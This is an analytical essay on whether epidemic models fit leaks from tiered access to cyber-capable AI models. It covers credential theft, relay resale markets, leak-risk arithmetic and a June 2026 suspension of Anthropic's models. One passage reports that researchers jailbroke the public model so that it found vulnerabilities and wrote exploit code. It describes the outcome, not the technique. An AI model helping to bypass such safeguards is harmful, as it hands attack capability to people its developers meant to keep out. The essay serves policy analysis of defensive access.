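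In March 2012 Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, a Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere. Within days, code that attacked the flaw appeared on a Chinese website. The researcher who discovered the flaw recognised his work in the code, and Microsoft said that details in the code matched information it had given to MAPP members. In May Microsoft expelled a Chinese security company, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, from MAPP for breaking its non-disclosure agreement.

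The expulsion prevented the company from leaking anything more through the programme, but only patching could make the code already in circulation harmless. The patch had been available for about seven weeks by the time of the expulsion, so the leak mainly hurt people who were slow to update. It gave attackers a working example sooner than they might have produced one themselves.

In July 2025, hackers broke into organisations around the world through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. The first attempts came a day before Microsoft released its first patches, but after MAPP members had reportedly received details of the flaws. Microsoft investigated whether the details had leaked through the programme. The timing was suspicious, but it didn't prove that a member was responsible, because the attackers could have discovered the flaws themselves or learned of them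 elsewhere.

In August, Microsoft told Bloomberg that it had limited what it shared with companies in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government, including China. Those companies would no longer get proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how to attack a flaw. Instead, they would get a general written description at the same time as the patch. Microsoft had not publicly blamed any of the companies for the SharePoint attacks.

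Microsoft can expel a company that breaks its promise, but a company may also be legally required to tell its government what it knows. Vetting the company's staff wouldn't remove that requirement, while withholding the code and the head start leaves the company with much less to pass on. Anthropic seems to have had a similar problem in mind when it began asking whether a government could force an applicant to hand over access.

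The comparison with AI has limits. Microsoft sends all MAPP members information about particular flaws, so it can compare a leak with what it sent. A member of Anthropic's highest tier can ask Mythos to search for flaws that nobody at Anthropic knows about. If an attacker used one of those flaws, Anthropic might not realise that its model had found it.

### Heavy use, many connections and high privilege

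Because the most active people do the most to spread disease in the 2021 epidemic model, it is tempting to look for their counterparts among the heaviest users of an AI model. But "highly active contacts" could mean three different things in an access programme:

- An account may use the model heavily, as when a firm runs agents day and night.
- It may have many connections, meaning that many employees, suppliers or customers can reach the model through it.
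- It may have high privilege, meaning that it faces few safeguards or can reach a model that most people cannot.

A large security company could have all three, but a freelancer with access to a restricted model has high privilege while using it very little.

| Case | Heavy use | Many connections | High privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Unknown | A contractor linked the model to a forum | Yes |
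| Keys stolen for Jet Night, 2026 | Yes, after the theft | Yes, through the resale service | None reported |
| Alibaba-linked campaign, April–June 2026 | High in total, low per account | One operation behind many accounts | None reported |
| MAPP leak, 2012 | Not relevant | Unknown | Yes |

The thief supplying Jet Night was a heavy user, but the reports don't mention heavy use by the victim before the theft. A thief's heavy use can help the victim discover a leak. An extra 500,000 calls a day would stand out at a firm that normally made 5,000. A firm whose agents already made two million calls a day would see a rise of only a quarter, and might attribute it to a busy week. Heavy use by members can therefore make a leak harder to notice, even if it doesn't make one more likely.

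The fake accounts show the opposite pattern. They averaged 26 exchanges a day each, so Anthropic could have capped every account at 100 without interfering much with the campaign. To find such a campaign, a developer has to recognise that thousands of lightly used accounts belong together, for example by looking for shared payment details or similar requests.

Connecting more people and services to a model can raise the risk of a leak even when nobody uses the model much. Suppose, for illustration, that each approved user has a 1% chance of losing a credential each year, independently of the others. An organisation with 25 users would then have about a 22% chance of at least one loss in a year, and one with 75 users would have about a 53% chance. These figures would be the same whether the users made ten requests a day or ten thousand. Contractors and connected services would add to the risk.

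High privilege can make each leak more harmful. The 2012 MAPP leak involved details of a single flaw, so no limit on usage volume would have prevented it. Likewise, an employee with access to a restricted tier could do serious harm by making a single request and passing on the resulting exploit.

A developer that wants to reduce leaks therefore needs more than a cap on its busiest accounts. A cap of 20,000 calls a day would have greatly limited the losses in the Jet Night case, but it wouldn't have prevented the theft. The developer can also limit the number of approved users, so that there are fewer credentials to lose, and narrow their permissions, so that an outsider gets less from each credential.

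No public data appear to give leak rates by volume of use, either for restricted tiers or for ordinary accounts. Calculating them would require knowing how much every member uses the model and which members leaked, including those whose leaks caused no visible trouble. The available evidence also overrepresents large leaks, which may make heavy users look more responsible for leaks than they are. A victim is likely to call Mandiant after a million-dollar bill, and a developer is more likely to notice millions of exchanges than one exploit that an employee copies into a private message.

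## Which assumptions of the epidemic model hold for access to AI models

The 2021 results depend on assumptions about how people meet, how infection passes between them and how it ends. Some of these assumptions also hold for access to AI models, but others fail in ways that would change the results.

### Chains of infection and a star of accounts

In the epidemic model, everyone who catches the disease can pass it on. The spread soon stops depending on the first patient, because the people that patient infected are still infectious after the patient recovers.

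Gozzi and colleagues note that their network, at any given step, consists mostly of separate stars, each with an active person in the middle. The disease spreads because these stars break up and form again around other people. Access to a hosted model is instead a single star that never breaks up, with the developer in the middle. Everyone who shares a member's account depends on that account, so the developer can cut them all off by closing it.

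The developer at the center of the star can't always see the users at its edge. *80,000 relay servers help users in China…* (Markovic, 2026) describes relays, servers that pool AI accounts and issue their own keys to customers, so that the developer sees only the relay. Researchers at the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days, and the count later passed 80,000. In one cluster, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays, about 13 per relay.

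Resale can multiply a leak. Let r be the average number of further resales per leaked access before somebody revokes it. One leak leads to r resales, which lead to r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the total number of leaked accesses, including the original, is

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

The total is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, only the number of buyers limits the total.

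This formula assumes that the developer has to find and revoke each person's access separately. That could happen if a thief took over an administrator's account and gave every buyer a different key. If all the buyers depend on one account, closing it ends their access at once. With resale at a steady rate, the average total is then e^r, where r is the number of times the original holder resells before the account closes.

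| r | Each access revoked separately | All access cut off at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 1 | No limit | 2.7 |
| 2 | No limit | 7.4 |

The last column has no threshold. More resale always means more leaked access, but it never produces an outbreak that outlives the account.

Nobody appears to have measured r. Reports on resellers suggest that resold access passes through few steps but reaches many people. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, describes four layers: merchants who register accounts in bulk, pools that combine dozens or hundreds of those accounts, relays that sell to the public, and the people who use them. Access spreads most at the last step. A configuration error at one reseller, Poison Claude, revealed that it had nearly 900 active users, according to Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground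 market for AI access*.

Those users have little reason to resell, because anyone they might sell to can buy from the same shop. Lenhard found price-comparison sites for relays, where the ten cheapest relays charged at least 94% less than the official price.

The average r can be misleading in a case like Poison Claude. If one reseller has 900 customers and none of them resells, there are 901 leaked accesses and 900 resales, so the average r is 0.999. An r this close to 1 makes the chain look close to explosive growth, although it has already stopped.

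Two other features of this market have no counterpart in the epidemic model. First, a pool can keep operating after an account is closed by switching to another, though accounts would be harder to obtain from a restricted tier because each one needs an approved member. Second, some resold access is fake. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines services that misrepresent which model they sell, and a buyer who gets a weaker model has received no restricted capability.

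Outputs and copied weights spread more like a disease, because people who have them can pass them on without the developer's involvement. But people who hold a secret exploit may keep it to themselves, since wide use would prompt a patch. And someone who publishes a copied model makes it available to everyone at once, rather than passing it from person to person. The assumption therefore fits outputs that people trade privately, but it fits resold access only while the accounts behind it stay open.

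### How unevenly people use AI models

The finding about very active people is strong when the exponent of the activity distribution is 2.1, as in the paper, and much weaker when it is 3.5. Usage data can show which exponent fits AI use better.

The most detailed figures come from Alibaba's cloud service. In *ServeGen*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 29 of the 2,412 clients using a small general-purpose model sent 90% of the requests it received over 48 hours. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, ten of 25,913 clients sent about half of the requests.

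Other measures show heavy concentration too. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports data from the corporate spending platform Ramp indicating that the top 1% of spenders provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. Hollick, in *The asymmetry of token consumption*, reports that the top 10% of users of the coding tool Cursor consumed nearly two thirds of its tokens over four weeks. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), 527 of the 2,635 users of a medical records tool ran 59% of its tasks.

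The last two columns below give the share of contacts that the same fraction of people would start in the epidemic model, calculated from its activity distribution.

| Data | Most active group | Observed share | Exponent 2.1 | Exponent 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04% of clients | About 50% of requests | 5% | 1% |
| Ramp | 1% of spenders | About 80% of revenue | 32% | 6% |
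| Alibaba, small model | 1.2% of clients | 90% of requests | 34% | 7% |
| Cursor | 10% of users | Nearly 67% of tokens | 62% | 25% |
| Medical records tool | 20% of users | 59% of tasks | 73% | 38% |

Every observed share is well above the corresponding value in the column for 3.5. The Cursor figure is close to the 2021 paper's assumption, and the Alibaba and Ramp figures show far more concentration.

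But a client in the Alibaba data may be a whole application. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers*, two customers, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, bring in close to a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and many programmers use each product. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) studied 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of another service. They also found many light users and a few very heavy ones, and suggest that some of the heavy users are automated applications, proxies or programs that route requests between models.

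Spending is also an imperfect measure of use. In early September, a million tokens cost an average of 90 cents from Anthropic and 48 cents from OpenAI, according to Ramp's data, so equal spending can mean very different amounts of use.

The Cursor and medical figures are probably better guides to a restricted tier, because both count individual users, and developers ban customer-facing products from these tiers or approve them separately. The medical researchers chose their 527 power users by how many tasks each ran on active days. Ranking everyone by total tasks would give the top fifth at least 59% of tasks.

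Heavy users increasingly run several agents at once. Among Cursor's most engaged users, 86.6% had started a new agent chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the 50th and 90th percentiles.

The epidemic model also assumes that each person's level of activity stays constant, but real users' activity varies. Of the 527 power users of the medical tool, 64 were active on only one day, and Xiang and colleagues found that the request rates of Alibaba's top clients fluctuated even when their other habits were stable. A developer who monitored only last month's busiest accounts would therefore miss some of the busiest accounts this month.

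In an epidemic, people with more contacts have disproportionate influence because they are more likely both to catch the disease and to pass it on. Heavy users of an AI model would have the same kind of influence only if their accounts leaked more often and each leak did more harm than one from a less active account.

Alibaba's 29 top clients, for example, would cause 1.2% of leaks if every client were equally likely to leak, but 90% if the chance of a leak were proportional to use. If the harm from each leak were also proportional to use, they would cause more than 90% of the harm, and possibly almost all of it.

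No public data show which of these best describes restricted tiers. Use is very uneven, as the model assumes, but the claim that a few heavy users therefore create most of the risk still needs evidence.

### Random partners and deliberate attackers

People in the epidemic model pick their partners at random, whether or not they are divided into groups, so nothing steers the disease toward people who are easy to infect.

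Some theft of AI access is nearly as indiscriminate, because the thieves don't have to choose their victims in advance. Kirk describes malware that is hidden in copies of popular video games and collects the tokens and keys that keep a user signed in. Researchers at the identity company Okta analysed one batch of stolen data from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. It held thousands of valid session tokens for major technology and AI providers and dozens of working API keys.

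But they can choose among the stolen tokens afterwards. Kirk found sellers advertising software that checks which stolen tokens still work. A seller who noticed that a token belonged to a member of a restricted tier could charge more for it.

An attacker who wants access to a particular tier can also start with its weakest member. Suppose, as an invented example, that a tier has 200 members, and that a break-in attempt succeeds 20% of the time against five of them and 1% of the time against the rest. An attempt on a randomly chosen member succeeds about 1.5% of the time, so an attacker who tries five different members at random has about a 7% chance of getting in. An attacker who knows which five are weak and tries each of them once has a 67% chance.

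Averages are therefore a poor guide to a tier's safety. If the developer removes the five weak members, the second attacker's chance of success on each attempt falls from 20% to 1%. If the developer instead halves the success rate against the other 195, that attacker's chance stays at 20%.

The assumption of random partners is reasonable for mass theft of credentials, but wrong for attackers who target a specific tier. Epidemiologists can model unequal popularity, as the 2017 work on attractiveness did, but a virus does not choose a new target when a precaution blocks it, whereas an attacker who fails at a bank may try its contractor next.

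### Use by honest members

Bubbles did worse in the simulations because extra meetings inside the group infected more members, who could then carry the disease outside.

When one defender honestly uses an AI model, for example to check a program, no other member becomes more likely to leak. In the household formula of Ball and colleagues, R* = μ_G(1 + μ_H), that would make μ_H, the number of further cases inside the household, zero. R* would then depend only on what crosses the boundary, so doubling the members' use of the model would not change it.

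After a break-in, an intruder can still move from one employee's account to another's, so μ_H may be above zero. But this movement depends on shared passwords and badly separated systems, and it would happen even if the employees seldom used the model.

Heavy honest use hides a thief's requests and also produces outputs that somebody has to store. A thief who breaks into a firm with 500 reports of unpatched flaws gets more than one who breaks into a firm with five. This risk depends on both how many flaws the model finds and how long they stay unpatched, so a firm that fixes flaws quickly could use the model heavily and have few dangerous reports on its servers at any time.

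Members' use of AI models can also protect outsiders, unlike meetings within a social bubble. OpenAI says its Daybreak suite includes a tool that continuously scans code, investigates what it finds and prepares patches for people to review. When the code is in a widely used product, a fix protects everyone who installs it.

That is the tool's purpose, but its benefit depends on whether and how quickly people apply the patches it proposes. A maintainer may ignore a patch, or customers may take months to install it. Publishing a fix can also help attackers for a while, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw.

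So the assumption that contact inside the group adds risk does not hold for honest use of a model. This is the most serious problem with applying the bubble result to AI access, because the extra meetings inside the group accounted for the whole difference between the policies in the main comparison.

### Revoked access, patched machines and leaks that never end

Everyone who catches the disease in the model eventually recovers and stays immune.

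Revoking access resembles recovery, because it stops further use and resale. When the developer has to revoke each access separately, the speed of revocation matters a great deal. Suppose each buyer resells once every 20 days on average. If revocation takes 18 days, r is 0.9 and a leak grows to ten accesses. If revocation takes ten days, r is 0.5 and the leak grows to two.

But the developer has to notice the leak first. Kirk describes a software architect who learned that somebody was using his account when a $25,000 bill arrived in April. A thief who wanted a single exploit from a restricted tier might add only a few dollars to the member's bill, and nobody would question that.

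Revoking a member's access does not always make them immune to leaking again. If a developer expels a dishonest member for good, that member can't leak again unless they get back in under another name. But a firm that lost a key to malware will probably get a new key and can lose that one too, like a person who can catch the disease again. With such diseases, repeated contact within a group can help the spread instead of hindering it, so the protective effect of bubbles may not carry over to AI access. The firm gains something closer to immunity only if it fixes the weakness that let the thief in, for example by restricting its keys to known network addresses.

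A patch gives lasting protection, but only against one flaw on one machine. A model that keeps finding new flaws is like a source of new strains, because earlier patches don't protect against them.

Other leaks never end, since nobody can recall a copied model or instructions for making a pathogen.

The formula for the reproduction number divides by the recovery rate, so it fails for such leaks, where the recovery rate is zero. Even somebody who passes a file on once every ten years will eventually pass it to more than one person, as long as people who want it remain. The harm may still fade, because a leaked exploit loses its value as machines are replaced, and a stolen model matters less once anyone can legally download an equally capable one.

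The assumption fits a stolen account reasonably well and an exploit partly. It doesn't fit copied models or dangerous biological instructions.

### When one escape is enough

When a disease has a reproduction number below 1, a few cases are tolerable because each leads to a short chain of infections. Population size hardly matters either, because a city of two million can have the same reproduction number as a town of 20,000.

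A tier can have a similar threshold if outsiders pass leaked outputs around, or if the developer has to revoke resold access one buyer at a time. But for some capabilities, a single leak could do most of the damage, such as when one person publishes a copied model or one group gets working instructions for a weapon. A low chance of further leaks would then do little to limit the harm.

The relevant figure is then the chance of at least one leak. If member i has a probability pᵢ of leaking in a year, and members leak independently, that chance is

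1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

The product is the probability that nobody leaks. The leak rates below are invented, since no developer has published real ones.

| Members and yearly leak rates | Average leaks a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 200 members at 0.1% | 0.20 | 18% |
| 2,000 members at 0.1% | 2.00 | 86% |
| 195 members at 0.1%, five at 5% | 0.45 | 36% |
| 195 members at 0.05%, five at 5% | 0.35 | 30% |
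| 195 members at 0.1%, the other five removed | 0.20 | 18% |

Adding members raises this chance even if the newcomers are as careful as everyone else. The chance also grows with time, rising from 18% to 63% over five years for the first group.

In the third row, five of the 200 members double the risk. Halving everyone else's leak rate lowers the risk from 36% to 30%, while removing those five lowers it to 18%. This resembles the finding that a few very active people can undo the caution of the rest, but here the cause is that the five are careless, badly protected or dishonest. They could be the lightest users in the tier.

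The formula overstates the danger if most leaks are harmless. Suppose only one leak in a hundred reaches someone willing and able to cause a catastrophe. The yearly chance of such a leak is then about 0.2% with 200 members and 2% with 2,000. For a capability that could kill many people, 2% a year may still be far too high.

The assumption that members leak independently is also questionable, because they share suppliers and software. If one flaw in a common sign-in service could expose all 200 members at once, leaks would come in clusters. With the same leak rate per member, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be lower than in the table, but a bad year would bring many more leaks.

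Whether r exceeds the threshold of 1 is therefore the wrong test for capabilities that can cause their greatest harm after a single leak. It is also a poor test for ordinary break-ins carried out with resold access, where harm probably grows steadily with the number of attackers. For these break-ins, the average number of leaks and the amount of use each one allows are more informative.

### What carries over

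| Assumption | Does it transfer? | Where it holds or fails |
|---|---|---|
| Activity is very uneven | Fully | Use is at least as concentrated as in the model in most of the data, though nobody has shown that heavy users leak more |
| Harm spreads in chains | Partly | Holds for privately traded outputs; resold access ends when the accounts behind it close |
| Partners meet at random | Partly | Roughly true of mass credential theft; false for attackers who look for the weakest member |
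| Cases end and leave immunity | Partly | Developers can revoke access and owners can patch machines; nobody can recall a copied model |
| A threshold separates small outbreaks from large ones | Partly | Possible where leaks spread from buyer to buyer; irrelevant where one escape is enough |
| Contact inside the group adds risk | Not at all for honest use | One member's use doesn't make another leak, and it may lead to repairs that protect outsiders |

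## When tiered access does better or worse than uniform restriction

An honest member's use of a model doesn't make other members leak, so the bubble simulations can't show whether tiered access does better than uniform restriction. That depends on how much access leaks, who gets it, and what the developer would have done instead.

### Compared with full withholding

A leaky tier always allows more misuse of a model than withholding it from all customers would, so the case for the tier has to rest on what defenders gain. The tier is worthwhile if

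D × b > L × h

Here D is the number of defensive uses and b is their average benefit, while L is the number of leaked uses and h is their average harm. (Attacks by dishonest members would add to the right-hand side.)

Suppose 1% of uses leak. Defensive uses then outnumber leaked ones by 99 to 1, so the tier is worthwhile as long as the average leaked use does less than 99 times as much harm as the average defensive use does good. If 5% of uses leak, that limit falls to 19 times.

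Many leaked uses are probably harmless, which keeps the average harm down. The forum members who got into Mythos Preview reportedly didn't use it for cybersecurity. But a very rare catastrophe can outweigh all the harmless uses. If one leaked use in 100,000 enabled an attack that did ten million times as much harm as a typical defensive use does good, that alone would raise h to 100 times b, and a 1% leak would be too much. The case for full withholding is therefore strongest when one leak could kill many people.

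Cybersecurity defenders have reported concrete gains. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to identify 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in Firefox 150. Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 had helped find 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. Cloudflare tested Mythos on live code in critical parts of its infrastructure, where the model combined minor bugs and wrote code to check whether attackers could exploit them.

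Mozilla's fixes benefit everyone who updates Firefox. They also reduce the harm of a leak, because an outsider with stolen access to Mythos can't use those 271 flaws against an updated browser. Defenders who work quickly therefore improve both sides of the formula.

Finding a flaw achieves little if nobody can fix it. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, point out that patching every vulnerability would be disruptive for hospitals and utilities, which must keep their systems running all day, and is often unnecessary. For these organisations, b may be small unless they also get help deciding which flaws matter and how to protect systems they can't patch.

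### Compared with equal safeguards

Equal safeguards can be strict or permissive. If Anthropic offered everyone only Fable, with its strict safeguards, adding a Mythos tier would create a chance of leaks without taking anything away from outsiders. The comparison would be the same as with full withholding.

If the safeguards are permissive, everyone can already make the requests that Fable would block. Adding a tier then takes capability away from outsiders, including attackers, though some of it leaks back to them. An example with invented numbers shows how much leakage this arrangement can tolerate.

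Suppose the public makes one million permissive requests and 0.5% of them are malicious. That gives 5,000 harmful requests. Now suppose the developer admits only vetted members, and the total stays at one million, including any leaked requests. Vetting keeps out most attackers, so only 0.05% of members' requests are malicious. But people who go looking for stolen access often want it for an attack, so 20% of leaked requests are malicious. If a share ℓ of all requests leaks, the number of harmful requests is

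1,000,000 × [0.0005(1 − ℓ) + 0.2ℓ]

The total number of harmful requests equals 5,000 when ℓ is about 2.26%. At that point, outsiders make about 4,510 of them and members make about 490. If only 1% of requests leak, the total is about 2,500, half as many as with permissive safeguards for everyone.

Holding total use fixed keeps the amount of useful work roughly equal, so the comparison isn't simply between more use and less. The general formula for the break-even leak is

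ℓ = (q − v)/(s − v)

where q is the malicious share of the public's requests, v is the malicious share of members' requests and s is the malicious share of leaked requests. The result is sensitive to all three.

| Change to the example | Share of requests that can leak before the tier does worse |
|---|---|
| None | 2.26% |
| 5% of leaked requests are malicious | 9.1% |
| 50% of leaked requests are malicious | 0.90% |
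| Only 0.1% of the public's requests are malicious | 0.25% |
| Safeguards for everyone stop half of the malicious requests | 1.0% |
| Members are as likely as the public to be malicious | 0% |

The last row shows that the tier's advantage comes from vetting. If vetting achieved nothing, members would be just as dangerous as the public, and any leak to more dangerous people would make the tier worse than uniform restriction. The bubble model has no counterpart to vetting. Infection begins with a random 1% of the population, so the people who form bubbles are no healthier than anyone else. A bubble that admitted only people with a recent negative test would be more like a tier.

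Vetting can also fail. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reports a warning from Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, that hackers were already buying American identities to reach restricted AI models, though it gives no figures. If enough attackers got through to raise the malicious share of members' requests from 0.05% to 0.3%, the break-even leak would fall from 2.26% to about 1.0%.

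Jailbreaks also affect this comparison. Few attackers would need one under permissive safeguards, but under tiered access they can still try to jailbreak the strict public version. If 1,000 harmful requests got through that way, the tier could leak only about 1.75% before it did worse than permissive safeguards.

Whether a leak of 2.26% is large depends on how it happens. In the example, it amounts to about 22,600 requests. The thief who supplied the resale service Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours. At that rate, 22,600 calls would take about 22 minutes, so a single undetected theft could use up the whole allowance. Many customers of such a service may only want cheap help with programming, however.

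### When heavy accounts leak more

Uneven use matters here if heavy accounts also leak a larger share of their requests. In the epidemic example, the most active 0.65% of people start 27% of contacts. Suppose heavy accounts likewise make 27% of all requests. If light accounts leak 1% of their requests, those leaks amount to 0.73% of all requests. The tier then breaks even when leaks from heavy accounts add another 1.53% of all requests, or about 5.65% of the requests those accounts make.

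Above that rate, the tier does worse than giving everyone permissive safeguards, even though the accounts behind nearly three quarters of the requests leak very little. But concentrated use does no damage by itself, because if heavy accounts leak only 1%, like everyone else, the tier produces about half as many harmful requests as permissive safeguards would.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

In June 2026, Anthropic went through several of these arrangements in about three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates.

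| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | Everyone | A small number of Project Glasswing partners |
| June 12–26 | Nobody | Nobody |
| June 26–30 | Nobody | A set of US organisations with government approval |
| From July 1 | Everyone, with a stricter filter | A set of US organisations, with plans to add more |

On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and its own staff. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality at once, so it disabled both models for everybody. Peter Swire, a former White House adviser who teaches cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, told Stokel-Walker that the administration had probably wanted this outcome and had used export controls as the legal tool.

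The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. The researchers had jailbroken the public version and nobody had leaked access to Mythos, so the episode is better evidence about the weaknesses of safeguards for the general public than about those of tiered access.

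It wasn't a clean test of full withholding either, because some early users kept the older Mythos Preview. In *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, Constantin (2026) names Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos among them, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost access. IBTimes UK reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, also lost access.

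The US government also cut off some of its own defenders. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the National Security Agency had told some analysts they would lose Mythos. A second person said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. An editor at The Economist, citing a US official, wrote that the agency's red teams, which attack its networks to test them, had also lost the model.

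Defenders said they had mainly lost time. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputity national cyber director, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test defensive methods before attackers learned to use such models fully. She warned that a blunt restriction could slow patching and push people towards less visible workarounds. More than a hundred executives and security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order.

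Other specialists thought the loss was smaller. In BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026), Victor Wieczorek of the security firm GuidePoint argued that the industry was paying too much attention to Mythos and to finding vulnerabilities. His team used language models for tedious work such as writing and reviewing long reports, which doesn't require the most capable model. Mythos 5 had also been available for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it.

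Nobody appears to have counted the flaws that went unfound or unpatched during the suspension. There is even less evidence about misuse. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received no reports of a concerning jailbreak that led to harm. If so, there was little misuse of Fable that anyone knew of for the suspension to prevent. But an attacker with a working jailbreak would be unlikely to report it, and Anthropic wanted the order lifted.

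Measuring the effect would require knowing how many attacks used these models before June 12 and what the attackers did afterwards. Any change over two or three weeks would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, especially if attackers switched to another model.

The lasting change was to the public safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The whole public was therefore slightly inconvenienced to close a gap that, according to Anthropic, had exposed only routine defensive work. Members of a tier with looser filters would have avoided this inconvenience.

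### Cheap and open models

Anthropic argued that little was at stake because other models could do the same things. When it reviewed the Amazon report, it found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. It also tested eight models on the single exploit, and all of them could reproduce it, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

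A leak adds harm only to the extent that outsiders couldn't have done the same thing with another model. Access to Mythos likewise adds benefit only beyond what defenders could do with the next best model. Both b and h in the earlier formula should therefore measure the difference from the best available substitute. If a better free model cut that difference by 80% for both attackers and defenders, the better policy would stay the same, but the choice would matter only a fifth as much.

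The open letter against the June order has this problem. Its signatories said the order had taken "the best models away from defenders", but SC Media quotes them as also saying that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, complained that the letter contradicted itself. Both statements can be true if Mythos is somewhat better than the alternatives, but then neither the loss to defenders nor the danger of a leak can be very large.

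Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. The tests on the Amazon report don't contradict this, since they covered only flaws that Fable revealed under one narrow jailbreak. A substitute that matches Mythos on easy flaws may do much worse on hard ones.

Less capable models have improved quickly. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes tests by XBOW, which builds automated penetration-testing tools. OpenAI's GPT-5 missed 40% of the vulnerabilities in one set of tests, while GPT-5.5 missed 10%. Six months before the August report, mid-range models struggled with moderately complex tasks that they can now largely complete. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, said that cheap models can sometimes overtake an expensive one because users can afford to run them for longer.

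Substitutes may not help attackers and defenders equally. An attacker can download any open model, but a bank or power company may have rules against using a Chinese one. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not". If he is right, open models reduce the extra harm from a leak more than they reduce the extra benefit of giving defenders access, which favours tiered access over withholding the model from everyone.

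They also limit how long restrictions are useful. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite estimates that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones. If a capability becomes freely available after five months, tiered access can give defenders a five-month lead, but restricting outsiders for another year would mostly inconvenience honest users. During the June suspension, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reported the argument that GLM-5.2, an open model from China's Zhipu AI, was already filling the gap.

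Anthropic's four proposed criteria for judging jailbreaks would also suit leaks. One is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. A developer could apply this criterion to each capability in a restricted tier every few months and release those that no longer give an attacker much advantage over existing tools.

### The case for differential access

In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) argues for differential access, which means shaping access to AI so that cyber defenders gain more than attackers. For lower-risk capabilities, IAPS proposes open access and active promotion. For medium-risk ones, it proposes controlled distribution that gives priority to certain defenders. Even for higher-risk capabilities, it proposes tiered access rather than full withholding, with select defenders getting capabilities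 that are off limits to others by default.

The argument for giving defenders early access assumes that dangerous capabilities will spread anyway. Within weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement, OpenAI released a model that scored close to it on cybersecurity tests, and the UK government estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt add that attackers will probably adopt these capabilities faster than most defenders, because attackers have direct incentives and fewer obstacles. Hospitals and utilities often lack the money, expertise or trust in AI to adopt them quickly. If everyone got a new model on the same day, attackers would benefit first, so defenders need to get it earlier.

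This is a good argument against simultaneous release, but only if defenders use the extra time. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt accept this and criticise Anthropic and OpenAI for focusing on who gets a model instead of how to use it. They also note that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so a hospital with access may not be able to afford much use. They want the US government to negotiate access for critical organisations, identify cheaper models that are good enough for defence, and develop tools that help operators protect systems they can't patch.

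### Who decides, and who gets left out

One objection is that differential access gives a few AI companies power over an entire industry. Axios observes that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI keep alarming capabilities from the public while making money from them, at a time when both were considering IPOs. A security vendor that gets Mythos may build products that a rejected competitor can't match. The AI company might also favour a large customer over a more deserving small one.

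OpenAI's answer to concerns about gatekeeping is to admit many more people. In a blog post quoted by Axios, the company said it aimed to make its tools "as widely available as possible while preventing misuse", using identity checks and monitoring. Anthropic has since opened its Defense Access tier to individuals and published criteria for its other tiers. Published criteria make a decision easier to challenge, although the companies still write the criteria and judge the applications. A wider programme also has more accounts that could leak, which makes it less secure.

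The June episode doesn't inspire much confidence in letting governments make the choice instead. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary's letter of June 26 cleared roughly a hundred or more US organisations to use Mythos 5, and that nobody published the list. On the same day, OpenAI said that only customers approved by the administration could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that there were about 20 of them and that OpenAI didn't name them either. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight."

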